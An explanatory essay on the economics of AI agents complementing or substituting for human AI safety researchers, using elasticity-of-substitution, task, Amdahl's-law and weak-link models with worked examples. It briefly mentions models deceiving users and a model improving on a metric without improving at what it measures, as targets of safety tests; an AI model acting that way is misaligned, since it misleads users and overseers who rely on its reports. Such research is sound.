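# AI as a complement to or substitute for human researchers: economic models and evidence for AI safety research

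## Research tasks, substitutes and complements

Economists call a technology a complement to human labor if it makes workers more valuable and a substitute if it makes them unnecessary. AI could be either for researchers, including those who work on AI safety. A safety team can assign coding and experiments to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. The team then has to decide whether hiring another researcher is worth more or less than before. Knowing that AI does a large part of the work doesn't settle this, because that could be true in either case.

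AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to prevent or contain the failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of the technical work as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides that work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that still happen. In a typical empirical project, a researcher might ask whether a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users, build a test for deception, run it on several models and publish the result.

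A *task* is a unit of work within such a project that a person or an AI can do, such as designing the experiment or writing its code. The *research pipeline* is the set of tasks that turn a question into a usable result, from choosing the question to checking and reporting the answer. Builders of automated researchers divide the pipeline into similar stages. The system in *FARS* (2026) has four: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Its designers accepted only proposals in AI and machine learning whose experiments need no human annotation and fit a fixed budget of computing power. The system can complete all four stages partly because these restrictions exclude questions that a machine could not take through the whole pipeline.

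### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on an empirical safety project, with 20 hours on choosing the question and designing the test, 50 on coding and running it, 15 on analyzing the results and 15 on writing them up. AI can do the last three tasks, which take 80 hours, and the researcher still does the first.

The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports dividing the tasks there. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares the choices of automated researchers with those that human researchers made in the same projects. In idea generation, the automated systems mostly failed to match the human choice of research gap, motivation and method. In experiment design, their mean score was 0.36, where 1 would be full agreement, and they did poorly on concrete choices such as baselines. In paper writing, where they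 started from the context and findings of the human project, they scored at least 0.58 on every dimension. Agreement with humans is an imperfect measure, because an idea that differs from the human one may be just as good.

The division between human and AI work is also less clear than the example suggests. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), people in the early stages of automation set the targets and broad directions, which fits the first 20 hours. But they also judge whether a finding holds outside the experimental setting, and whether a model has improved on a metric without improving at what the metric is meant to measure. These judgments are part of the analysis, which the example assigns to AI. Even seemingly mechanical work involves choices. An agent trying to provoke a model into misbehaving has to decide which behaviors to look for, what environment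 to build and how to interpret the transcript, so a team that hands over the 50 hours of coding also hands over some of these decisions.

The work that takes up the 20 human hours could also be automated. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person names only an area, in one or two sentences, and the agent writes candidate questions and picks one. It produced 77 candidates across nine fields, and all five of its runs produced a paper that was reviewed by AI and revised. However, the fields were societal problems with open data, which are far from AI safety, and a completed run is weak evidence that the question was worth asking. Still, the 20 hours are best read as a figure for one point in time.

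### Substitutes, complements and the elasticity between them

The *marginal product of a researcher* is the extra research output from adding one researcher, with all else held fixed. AI labor is a *complement* to researchers when more or cheaper AI labor raises the value of an additional researcher, and a *substitute* when it lowers the demand for researchers. AI labor can meet both definitions at once.

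*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If AI labor becomes one percent cheaper relative to human labor, a team that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of AI to human labor by σ percent. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and when σ is above 1, the more abundant input can largely replace it.

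Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, put numbers on the difference with a standard formula. Output Y depends on a technology input A and a human input H, with equal weights:

Y = [0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

They start from 10 units of each input and double the technology. The first two rows below are their results, and the others follow from the same formula. The human share is the part of output that would go to people if every unit of each input earned its marginal product.

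| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with A = 10, H = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output with A = 20, H = 10 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Output with A = 1,000, H = 10 | 19.8 | 434 |
| Output with A = 1,000, H = 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Marginal product of human input as A goes from 10 to 20 | 0.50 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Human share as A goes from 10 to 20 | 50% → 67% | 50% → 36% |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and human input is fixed at 10, output stays below 20 however much AI is added, and it falls to zero without human input. If σ is 5, a team with 10 units of human input and 1,000 units of AI would lose only about 3 percent of its output if it removed all the human input.

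Economists often summarize this as a rule. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, states the usual form, that cheaper AI lowers the demand for labor when σ is above 1 and raises labor's marginal product when σ is below 1. In the table, however, the marginal product of human input rose in both columns, though only slightly when σ was 5. The human share, by contrast, changes direction at σ = 1. The rule is exact for a team with a fixed budget and fixed salaries, because a smaller share of the same money pays for fewer people, but not for a team whose budget can grow.

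The marginal product of labor itself falls only if another input is in short supply. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes a case in which labor and AI work alongside another input. Once labor and AI are similar enough, more AI lowers both the marginal product of labor and the wage. In safety research, the other input could be computing power for experiments. Suppose output is the square root of the product of computing power and total labor, and AI and human labor are interchangeable. If a team has 100 units of computing power and 10 researchers, an eleventh researcher adds 1.54 units of output. If the team first adds AI labor equal to 90 researchers, the next human adds only 0.50, because the same computing power is shared across ten times as much labor.

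In the 100-hour project, substitution is easy (high σ) within the coding task and hard (low σ) across tasks. An hour of AI coding can replace an hour of human coding, but no amount of extra coding makes up for a badly chosen question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research this way. Human and AI labor add up within a task that AI can do, only people can do the remaining tasks, and the tasks combine with a σ below 1. An agent can therefore replace a researcher's coding work while making the same researcher's judgment more valuable.

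### Value, headcount, pay and budget share

Arguments over whether AI is good or bad for researchers tend to conflate four outcomes that can move in different directions: the value of one more researcher, the number of researchers employed, their pay, and their share of the research budget.

For example, a funder might buy 200 projects a year from a team of 10 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. At 100 hours per project, each researcher completes 20, so the funder needs all ten. If AI takes over 80 of the 100 hours, each researcher can complete 100 projects a year, a fivefold rise in marginal product, counted in projects. Projects also become cheaper. If the funder then doubles its order to 400, the work takes 8,000 human hours, or four researchers. Employment falls from ten to four even though the value of an additional researcher has risen.

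The two are compatible because the number of projects the funder ordered grew more slowly than the researchers' productivity. If the order had grown more than fivefold, past 1,000 projects, the team would have had to hire. A researcher's value in dollars also rose less than fivefold, because the four-hundredth project is worth less to the funder than the two-hundredth was.

Calculating the other two outcomes requires prices. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents look for ways to fix known faults in models, gives about $4 an hour for running one automated researcher and $150 an hour for the human researchers. If an AI hour does the work of a human hour, which is a generous assumption, a project that used to cost $15,000 now costs $3,000 in salaries and $320 in AI labor. The human share of the budget falls from 100 percent to about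 90 percent, a small drop for a team that has lost six of its ten members. The drop would be larger if AI labor cost more or if the budget included computing power for the experiments, and smaller if it included human time for checking the agents' work.

Pay could rise or fall. If the six people who lost their posts can all do the remaining work, competition for the four jobs pushes pay down. If few people can choose questions and design tests well, those few can ask for more. The funder could afford to double their pay to $300 an hour, because a project would then cost $6,320, less than half the old price.

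Automation can move employment and pay in opposite directions. Steele and Cruz report Autor and Thompson's finding that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers and lowers wages, while automating its inexpert tasks leaves it open to fewer workers and raises wages. The finding concerns occupations in general. If it applies to safety research, the effect of automating coding depends a good deal on whether coding was an expert or a routine part of the job.

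### What AI can do and what it has taken over

The 80 hours in the example are hours of work that AI can do, and it may have taken over fewer. Readers can easily confuse the two in the figures laboratories publish on how much of their research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. They add that people may keep their jobs even then, because of regulation or because the technology spreads slowly. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A safety team that shares this worry may also keep people on tasks that an agent could do.

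Across the economy in late 2025, language models were doing much less than they feasibly could. Steele and Cruz describe a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory, who took tasks that a language model could feasibly do and estimated from usage records to what extent Anthropic's model Claude was handling them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average occupation scored 0.08 and the highest 0.73. These figures probably understate present use because they exclude other companies' models and are a year old in a fast-changing field.

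AI labor can also be too scarce to cover every task it is able to do. Tadepalli measures it in researcher-equivalents, so one unit does the work of one human researcher. Suppose 10 researchers work with 10 units of AI labor, and AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. The best allocation spreads the 20 units evenly across all the tasks. Four researchers do the 20 percent of tasks that AI cannot do, and the other six work alongside the AI on tasks it could do alone if there were more of it. An extra researcher adds one unit of research, the same as before AI arrived.

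People stop doing the automatable tasks entirely only when AI labor reaches 40 researcher-equivalents, four times the human team. Beyond that point, the human-only tasks limit total output, and each additional researcher becomes more valuable. With AI labor worth 400 researchers and a σ of 0.5 between tasks, an eleventh researcher adds about 12 units of research under the formula, up from one before.

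## Task models: which work moves to machines and who gains

Once AI labor is plentiful, teams will move a task from people to AI if AI can do it and costs less. Economists' task models account for both ability and cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use one to interpret changes in American employment. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, survey the later versions and set out the mathematics.

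### How the boundary moves

In the survey's basic model, as in Tadepalli's, output requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another (their elasticity of substitution, written λ here, is below 1). Within each task, labor and machines are perfect substitutes, so the task goes to whichever does it at lower cost. For example, an agent that costs $4 an hour and takes ten times as long as a researcher does an hour of the researcher's work for $40, so it gets the task if the researcher earns $150 an hour. A task the agent can't do stays with the researcher at any wage.

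Automation moves tasks from people to machines that can now do them at lower cost. Acemoglu and his coauthors distinguish this from making machines better at tasks they already do, which takes no work away from anyone and, in the model, always raises real wages.

For a single kind of worker, the model gives the wage w as

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) · A^(1 − 1/λ) · Γ^(1/λ)

Here y is output, ℓ is the number of workers, A is their general productivity, and Γ is labor's task share, roughly the fraction of the work that falls to people. If ℓ and A stay the same, then for small changes

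percentage change in w ≈ (1/λ) × (percentage change in y + percentage change in Γ)

Automation lowers labor's task share, Γ (the *displacement effect*), but it also lowers costs and so raises output, y (the *productivity effect*). Suppose λ is 0.5 and automation reduces Γ by 10 percent. The wage falls by about 12 percent if output rises by 4 percent, but it rises by about 10 percent if output rises by 15 percent. Labor's share of income falls in both cases. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation always lowers this share, and only new tasks for people push it back up (the *reinstatement effect*).

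The displacement effect is clear in American data. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 percent and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent relative to other groups. Because the method measures only relative losses, it can't detect a productivity effect that raised everyone's wage together, so a group that fell behind may still have earned more than before.

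### The example project

AI does 80 hours of the work in the 100-hour project, so an unchanged order of 200 projects a year needs two researchers instead of ten. The displacement effect is the loss of eight posts. The productivity effect is that projects become cheaper, so the funder orders more of them, and every additional 100 projects a year adds one post. Doubling the order, as the funder did earlier, restores two of the eight lost posts.

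The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper AI is than the people it replaces. The next table holds the funder's spending at $3 million a year and changes only the cost of AI. A real funder might spend more or less as that cost changes, depending on its demand for research.

| Cost of AI per human hour replaced | Cost of a project | Projects per year | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
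| No AI | $15,000 | 200 | 10 |
| $140 | $14,200 | 211 | 2.1 |
| $75 | $9,000 | 333 | 3.3 |
| $30 | $5,400 | 556 | 5.6 |
| $4 | $3,320 | 904 | 9.0 |

AI takes over the same 80 hours of work in each of the last four rows. When AI costs $4 an hour, the savings pay for so many more projects that nine of the ten researchers keep their jobs. At $140 an hour, the researchers lose just as many tasks, but the funder saves only 5 percent, so it has almost nothing extra to spend on the work that still needs people.

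So the worst case for labor is AI that is just good enough to replace a person and barely cheaper. Contrary to the usual fear, Acemoglu and Restrepo don't see "brilliant" automation technologies as the threat. They call automation that mostly removes jobs "so-so automation", Axios reports in *The problem with automation* (2019).

A research agent that costs $4 an hour but has to run 35 times to produce one usable result costs $140 for each hour of work it replaces, which brings it closer to this case. Researchers receive part of the extra money as paid hours if they have to sort the good runs from the bad ones, but they get none of it if it all goes on computing power.

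The table also shows that employment rises when AI that has already taken over the tasks becomes cheaper. As its price falls from $140 to $4, AI displaces no more work, and employment recovers from two researchers to nine. A team's first, barely competitive agents could therefore reduce employment more than their successors would, provided that the successors don't take over the remaining 20 hours as well.

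*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie 2026), a short working paper, derives a threshold for whether AI enlarges or shrinks a research team. A laboratory has a leader, whose judgment is in fixed supply, and members who share the work with AI. Let r be the price of an AI task as a fraction of what a member costs, and let β (below 1) measure how well output keeps pace as the laboratory expands under the same leader. When AI takes over the first 1 percent of tasks, costs fall by (1 − r) percent and the laboratory expands by (1 − r)/(1 − β) percent. Each unit of output now needs 1 percent less work from members, so their number grows only if r is below β. With Fourie's benchmark β of 0.6, AI that costs at least 60 percent as much as a member shrinks the team from the start. If AI costs 10 percent as much, the team grows until AI does about 93 percent of the tasks, then shrinks.

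This result is much better for researchers than the table's because it assumes that the amount of work expands. At the example's prices ($4 against $150), a project costs 78 percent less, and Fourie's laboratory would respond by doing about 43 times as much work. Few funders of safety research could pay for that much work, and few leaders could find enough questions worth asking.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the skill a job demands

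In the table, every human hour counts as equally skilled. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain why automating a job's expert tasks has the opposite effect on pay from automating its inexpert ones. In their model, everyone in a job has to do all of its tasks, and people can do only tasks at or below their own level of expertise. If machines take over the expert tasks, less expert people can enter the job, which adds workers and lowers pay. Automating the inexpert tasks instead reduces the number of workers and raises pay.

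Their running example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took some training, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

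Autor and Thompson found the same pattern more widely. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained, and estimated the expertise each task required from how rare and specialized the words in its description were. Across 303 occupations, losing tasks that required little expertise was associated with higher pay and lower employment, while losing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and higher employment. Employment also fell in occupations that lost more tasks than they gained, an effect separate from that of expertise.

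It is less obvious why employment should fall when machines take over only the easy tasks, since anyone who could do the whole job can presumably still do the hard part. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to a shortage of expertise. They acknowledge that the remaining accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that employers didn't need more of their work. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is elastic. That assumption could easily fail in AI safety, a small field with a few large funders.

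Suppose an agent takes over writing experiment code in a safety team. Research leads, for whom coding is a side task, would spend more of the week choosing questions and deciding whether to believe the results. Autor and Thompson's account implies that leads' pay would rise and there would be fewer of them. For a research engineer, the same code may be the hardest part of the job. People with much less training could do the remaining work of starting runs, watching for crashes and collecting the output, so engineers' pay would fall and more people could become engineers.

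The engineer's prospects could instead resemble the lead's. If the agent writes only the routine code and leaves the engineer to work out why a training run has failed for no visible reason, the job will require more expertise.

The engineer's job may also disappear. The model assumes that someone in the occupation still has to do the remaining tasks. Somebody still had to stock the shelves after computers took over the inventory records, but a lead with a few agents might start the runs without an engineer. Employment of engineers would then fall along with their pay.

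The tasks left to people can also gain value because more depends on them. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, add the quality of work to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, with one task's quality multiplying another's. Their example is American cotton weavers in the 19th century. As machines took over more of the weaving, each weaver tended more looms, so how fast she fixed a broken thread mattered more. The labor time for a yard of cloth fell by 98 percent over the century, and about a quarter of the fall came from better work by the weavers rather than from new inventions. The weavers' real pay rose substantially. An engineer who supervises 20 agents is in a similar position, because a mistake in the instructions spoils 20 runs.

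### Tasks that AI opens and tasks that it concentrates

Even when people keep a task, AI can change who is able to do it. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) say that AI "opens" a task when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that more people can do it, as with data analysis in the social sciences. AI "closes" a task when it helps only those who already have a scarce skill, which concentrates the work among experts. In theoretical physics, for instance, AI tools may benefit only those who can formulate good hypotheses for the tools to work on.

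Safety research probably has tasks of both kinds. A specialist in election law could use an agent to build a test of whether a model manipulates voters, a job that used to require an engineer. But a tool that searches a model's internal workings for signs of deception might be useful only to someone who can tell a real mechanism from a coincidence.

Opening a task to more people helps the newcomers and reduces the premium that specialists earned. The effect on the team's output depends on which tasks were short of people. In the formal model behind the distinction, *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), productivity is especially sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, while pay inequality comes from people crowding into a few tasks. *AI in Science* measures how evenly tasks are staffed with a geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one task has few people.

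Suppose 12 researchers divide evenly among choosing questions, running experiments, analyzing results and checking them. With three people on each task, the geometric mean is 3. If AI opens up experiments to more people and the split becomes 1, 7, 3 and 1, the average is still 3, but the geometric mean falls to 2.1. The team can then run many more experiments than it can plan or check. Agrawal and colleagues describe something like this in materials science, where AI attracts people to designing new compounds and leaves few to synthesize them.

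A second version of the model divides scientists by whether they know how to use AI. In this version, progress in AI raises the pay of those who do relative to those who don't. As more scientists learn to use AI, this gap shrinks and the whole field gains more. A team in which only two people can direct agents well therefore has a reason to train the others.

Even if more people can do a task, more people won't necessarily do it. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) extends this distinction from individuals to teams. A researcher who can now do the statistics alone no longer needs the colleague who used to help, so each project uses fewer people for the task even though many more people across the field can do it.

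### Research assistants and the route to seniority

Task models take people's skills as given, but junior researchers acquire theirs partly by doing the tasks that AI is taking over. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang 2025) models one market where this matters, the market for pre-doctoral research assistants in economics and related social sciences. These assistants often do what Wang calls "hope labor", accepting much less than finance or technology firms would pay them in the hope of a strong recommendation letter.

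The model has three stages. First, a professor hires assistants and promises them honest recommendation letters, and the professor's reputation makes the promise credible. The assistants then produce research with AI, which replaces them in some tasks and makes them more productive in others. Finally, they compete for a fixed number of doctoral places, and admission depends on an applicant's rank rather than the absolute quality of the work.

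AI reduces professors' need for assistants if it mostly replaces tasks, but it makes small teams of very good assistants more valuable if it mostly raises their productivity.

Professors also differ in what they want. Some care about the number of papers and value the tenth as much as the first. Others care about a few outstanding papers and value N of them in proportion to log(1 + N), so the first is worth about seven times as much as the tenth. Professors who want many papers adopt automation and hire assistants as "project managers" who keep the papers moving. Those who want a few outstanding ones use AI to support "idea generators", and train assistants for that role.

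The assistants may end up worse off even though they are more productive. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places, and 25 of them have strong records. If the places go at random to people in that group, each has an 80 percent chance. If AI raises the number of applicants with equally strong records to 60, the chance falls to 33 percent, and applicants have to do more to stand out.

A strong record also reveals less about the person behind it. Assistants can pass off an AI system's routine output as their own effort, which Wang calls "effort laundering". To write a credible recommendation letter, a professor then has to rely on creative work they saw the assistant do. Wang suggests that assistants disclose their use of AI, and that supervisors hold short oral exams and check whether results replicate.

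The model is theoretical, and recommendation letters may matter less in AI safety than in economics. But a safety fellowship whose graduates compete for a fixed number of research posts would have the same structure. Routine work used to get research done, train junior researchers and show supervisors which of them were good. Giving the work to an agent achieves only the first, which is also the only one the cost test in a task model includes. A team that saves money by hiring no juniors may have nobody ready to become a lead in five years. Fourie raises the same concern, that if people learn judgment by doing the execution, automating it could reduce the supply of judgment on which the size of his laboratory depends. No single team has much reason to prevent this, because the people it trains can leave for another.

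AI could also help junior researchers learn faster. A junior who uses agents to design ten experiments in the time one used to take gets ten chances to find out that an idea was bad. Wang's "idea generators" are in roughly this position, unlike his "project managers". How juniors become senior researchers therefore depends at least as much on what supervisors ask them to do with the time they save as on how many tasks AI takes over.

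### What task models assume away

The cost test compares the cost of human and machine code one task at a time and assumes that the choice has no effect on the rest of the project. This assumption often fails in research. A researcher who writes the code for a test of deception may notice that the scoring counts refusals as honest answers, and will remember this when analyzing the results. In Autor and Thompson's everyday example of linked tasks, most professionals file their own travel receipts, although the work needs no expertise, because only the traveler knows what each expense was for.

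Such links between tasks change the numbers. Handing over the 50 hours of coding saves $7,300. If the researcher then needs 15 more hours to understand the results because they no longer know the code, the saving falls to $5,050. The handover is still worthwhile, but the project now takes 35 human hours instead of 20, and an order of 200 projects needs 3.5 researchers instead of two. If the researcher skips the 15 hours and misses the scoring error, the whole project may be worthless. O-ring models address this possibility.

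Task models also assign each task entirely to a person or a machine. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that splitting a task is often cheaper. The cost of AI rises steeply as it approaches perfect accuracy, so a firm may do best to buy a fairly accurate system and pay people to handle what it gets wrong. For computer vision, in which AI interprets images, they estimate that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11 percent of the labor cost of the relevant tasks, mostly by automating them in part. When many firms share one system, they can spread its cost and automate much more. Safety teams mostly rent general-purpose models that millions of others use, so they are closer to the shared case, and the argument for splitting tasks is weaker for them than for a firm acting alone.

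Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do. The model needs some restriction of this kind to have a well-behaved solution, and the assumption is reasonable for industrial robots. For AI research, however, it rules out the largest worry about jobs, which is that researchers will have no such tasks left. The model can therefore show how much researchers gain or lose while they keep some tasks, but not whether they will keep any.

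## Amdahl's law and bottleneck models of research

Even if people keep only a small part of a project, that part can set the pace for the rest. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this point about computers in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts limit how fast the whole program can get. Amdahl's law applies to any process in which one part gets faster:

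speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is how many times faster it gets.

In the 100-hour project, AI takes over 80 hours of work, so p is 0.8. If agents work ten times as fast as the researcher, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. If they work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 hours. The 20 hours of human work remain however fast the agents are, so the speedup can never exceed 5.

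Once agents are ten times as fast, giving them more of the work saves more time than speeding them up further. Doubling their speed would cut the project from 28 hours to 24. Giving them half of the researcher's remaining 20 hours of work, without making them any faster, would cut it to 19.

The ceiling also falls if using AI creates work for people. If a researcher needs 15 extra hours to make sense of results from an agent's code, the project can go at most 2.9 times as fast.

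### Faster projects and more projects

The 28 hours include the time the researcher spends waiting while the agents work. With enough agents, a researcher who starts another project instead of waiting can complete 100 projects a year, as in the earlier example, even if the agents are no faster than a person. Each project then still takes 100 hours from start to finish, but the researcher has five under way at once.

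If agents were ten times slower than a person, a project would take 820 hours, and the researcher would have to run 41 projects at once to stay busy. Few people could remember what 41 experiments were for, so slow agents reduce output in practice.

A team that has to test a model before its release date cares about how long one project takes, while a funder that wants many separate studies cares more about how many projects are completed. Hiring another researcher increases the number of projects but does little to shorten each one, unless two people can split the 20 hours. The time per project also matters when each result determines the next question, because the researcher can't start the next step while waiting.

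### Why the ceiling can be higher than Amdahl's

Amdahl's law assumes that the work itself stays the same, with one set of experiments for each question. But if experiments become cheap, a team will run more of them. Tadepalli's model allows for this. Suppose there are L researchers and AI labor worth X researchers, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which is below 1. The most research the team can produce is then

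R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is no more than X/(L + X). Above that share, AI labor is too scarce to cover its tasks alone, and R is simply L + X.

With unlimited AI labor, output approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The next table applies this formula to the example, where α is 0.8.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Ceiling on output per researcher |
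|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 62 |

When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions and Amdahl's law sets the ceiling. When σ is higher, doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up can partly make up for doing less of the tasks that still take human time. A researcher who can run only one experiment may spend all 20 hours choosing and designing it. With agents to run ten, the same researcher could spend two hours on each of ten rougher designs and see which ones produce useful results. Together, the ten rough experiments can easily be worth more than the one careful experiment, even if they are worth less than ten careful ones.

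At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling of 25 is the product of two fivefold gains. The first comes from people concentrating on the fifth of the tasks that only they can do, and the second comes from AI greatly increasing the output of the other tasks. Even 16 researcher-equivalents of AI labor per human bring a team only halfway to the ceiling.

Nobody has estimated σ between research tasks directly. Tadepalli takes a baseline of 0.61 from the research institute Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling in the example runs from 5 to about 13,000, so knowing that AI can do 80 percent of the tasks is very little help in predicting how much research a team could eventually produce.

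### How a researcher's value rises and then falls

The formula also gives the marginal product of a researcher. Raising both sides to the power (σ−1)/σ and differentiating with respect to L gives

marginal product = ((1 − α) · R / L)^(1/σ)

The quantity in parentheses compares total output with the labor on each human-only task, L/(1 − α). The marginal product is therefore high when the team produces a lot of research but has few people on each task that only people can do.

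The next table is calculated from Tadepalli's model and does not appear in the paper. It assumes 100 human researchers, AI labor equivalent to 9,900 researchers, and a σ of 0.5. The last column is the share of output the human researchers would receive if each earned their marginal product.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Output added by one more researcher | Researchers' share of output |
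|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 396 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 2,152 | 18.5 | 86% |
| 90% | 5,500 | 30 | 55% |
| 95% | 8,609 | 18.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

As AI automates more of the tasks in research, a researcher's value rises to 30 times its initial level and then falls back to where it started. Until 90 percent of tasks are automated, each newly automated task frees people to work on the tasks that limit the team's output. After that, the 100 people share so few tasks that those tasks are no longer bottlenecks. At 99 percent, the human tasks have as much labor as the others, and a researcher is worth exactly one unit of AI labor. The team's output nearly doubles between 90 and 99 percent, while the researcher's value falls.

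So a team can't conclude that the value of another researcher will keep rising just because it is rising now. Another researcher would add 18.5 units to a team at 80 percent, where that value is still rising, and the same amount to a team at 95 percent, where it is falling.

The position of the peak depends on how much AI labor there is. With 900 units, the peak is 4.3 and comes when AI can do 68 percent of the tasks. With 99,900 units, it is about 266 and comes at 97 percent. The elasticity σ matters less. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the peak is about 25 and comes at 87 percent.

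All these figures assume, generously, that any researcher can move to any remaining task. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and only 20 of the 100 researchers can do the rest, another researcher like those 20 would add 74 units. Another like the other 80 would add 0.02, because that researcher would compete directly with abundant AI labor. The average value of a researcher on such a team would describe neither group well.

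### Weak links

Tadepalli adapts a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which describes tasks with a σ below 1 as "weak links" because the scarcest of them limit the total. The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some sectors become much more productive, as farming did, they shrink as a share of the economy, while the sectors that are hard to improve take up a growing share.

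Aghion and colleagues apply this to the production of ideas. A single round of automation concentrates researchers on fewer tasks and raises their output, but in the long run growth returns to its old rate if ideas get harder to find. If machines instead take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the number of researchers per human task grows exponentially, so research output can keep growing even if the total number of researchers stays fixed.

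In their simulation of the wider economy, people's share of the tasks shrinks toward zero in this way, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. This result differs from the bottom row of the last table because machines become abundant fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks scarce. If automation is fast compared with investment in machines, workers' share of income can fall to zero in their model too.

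Their results also depend heavily on σ. If it is below 1, only automating every task produces explosive growth. If it is exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction is sufficient. If it is above 1, researchers aren't a necessary input, and accumulating machines is enough.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for weak links in American data by asking what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. About 87 percent of the growth in private-sector productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. For a research team, this suggests that better coding agents will add fairly little once coding requires few resources, and that most of the later gains will come from automating other tasks.

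The 87 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to determine which tasks machines took over in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume a σ of 0.3, based on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. Their other, simpler evidence for weak links is that the share of private-sector income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ is below 1, this share should fall, because the price of an abundant input drops faster than its use grows.

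In simulations of future growth, the rate reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) takes its example of a weak link from research, where computers can invert matrices at great speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its risks forward, because a bad actor needs to damage only one link, for instance by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system.

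### How fast the human share is shrinking

Whether human researchers stay valuable depends on how fast the share of tasks AI can do grows relative to the amount of AI labor. Tadepalli estimates both growth rates to find out whether AI research could keep accelerating without new chips or researchers, a scenario called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

For research to accelerate, AI has to improve in two ways. It has to become able to do more of the tasks, or human work will hold research back. It also has to produce more research from the same computing power, or a fixed amount of AI labor will be spread over more and more tasks. Each improvement has to be fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

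To estimate growth in AI labor, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls. Together they imply that the same chips do about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has produced slightly more than a doubling of AI labor, which is just enough for acceleration.

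The share of tasks is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli subtracts the part of this growth due to more computing power and gets a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, above the 1 needed for acceleration.

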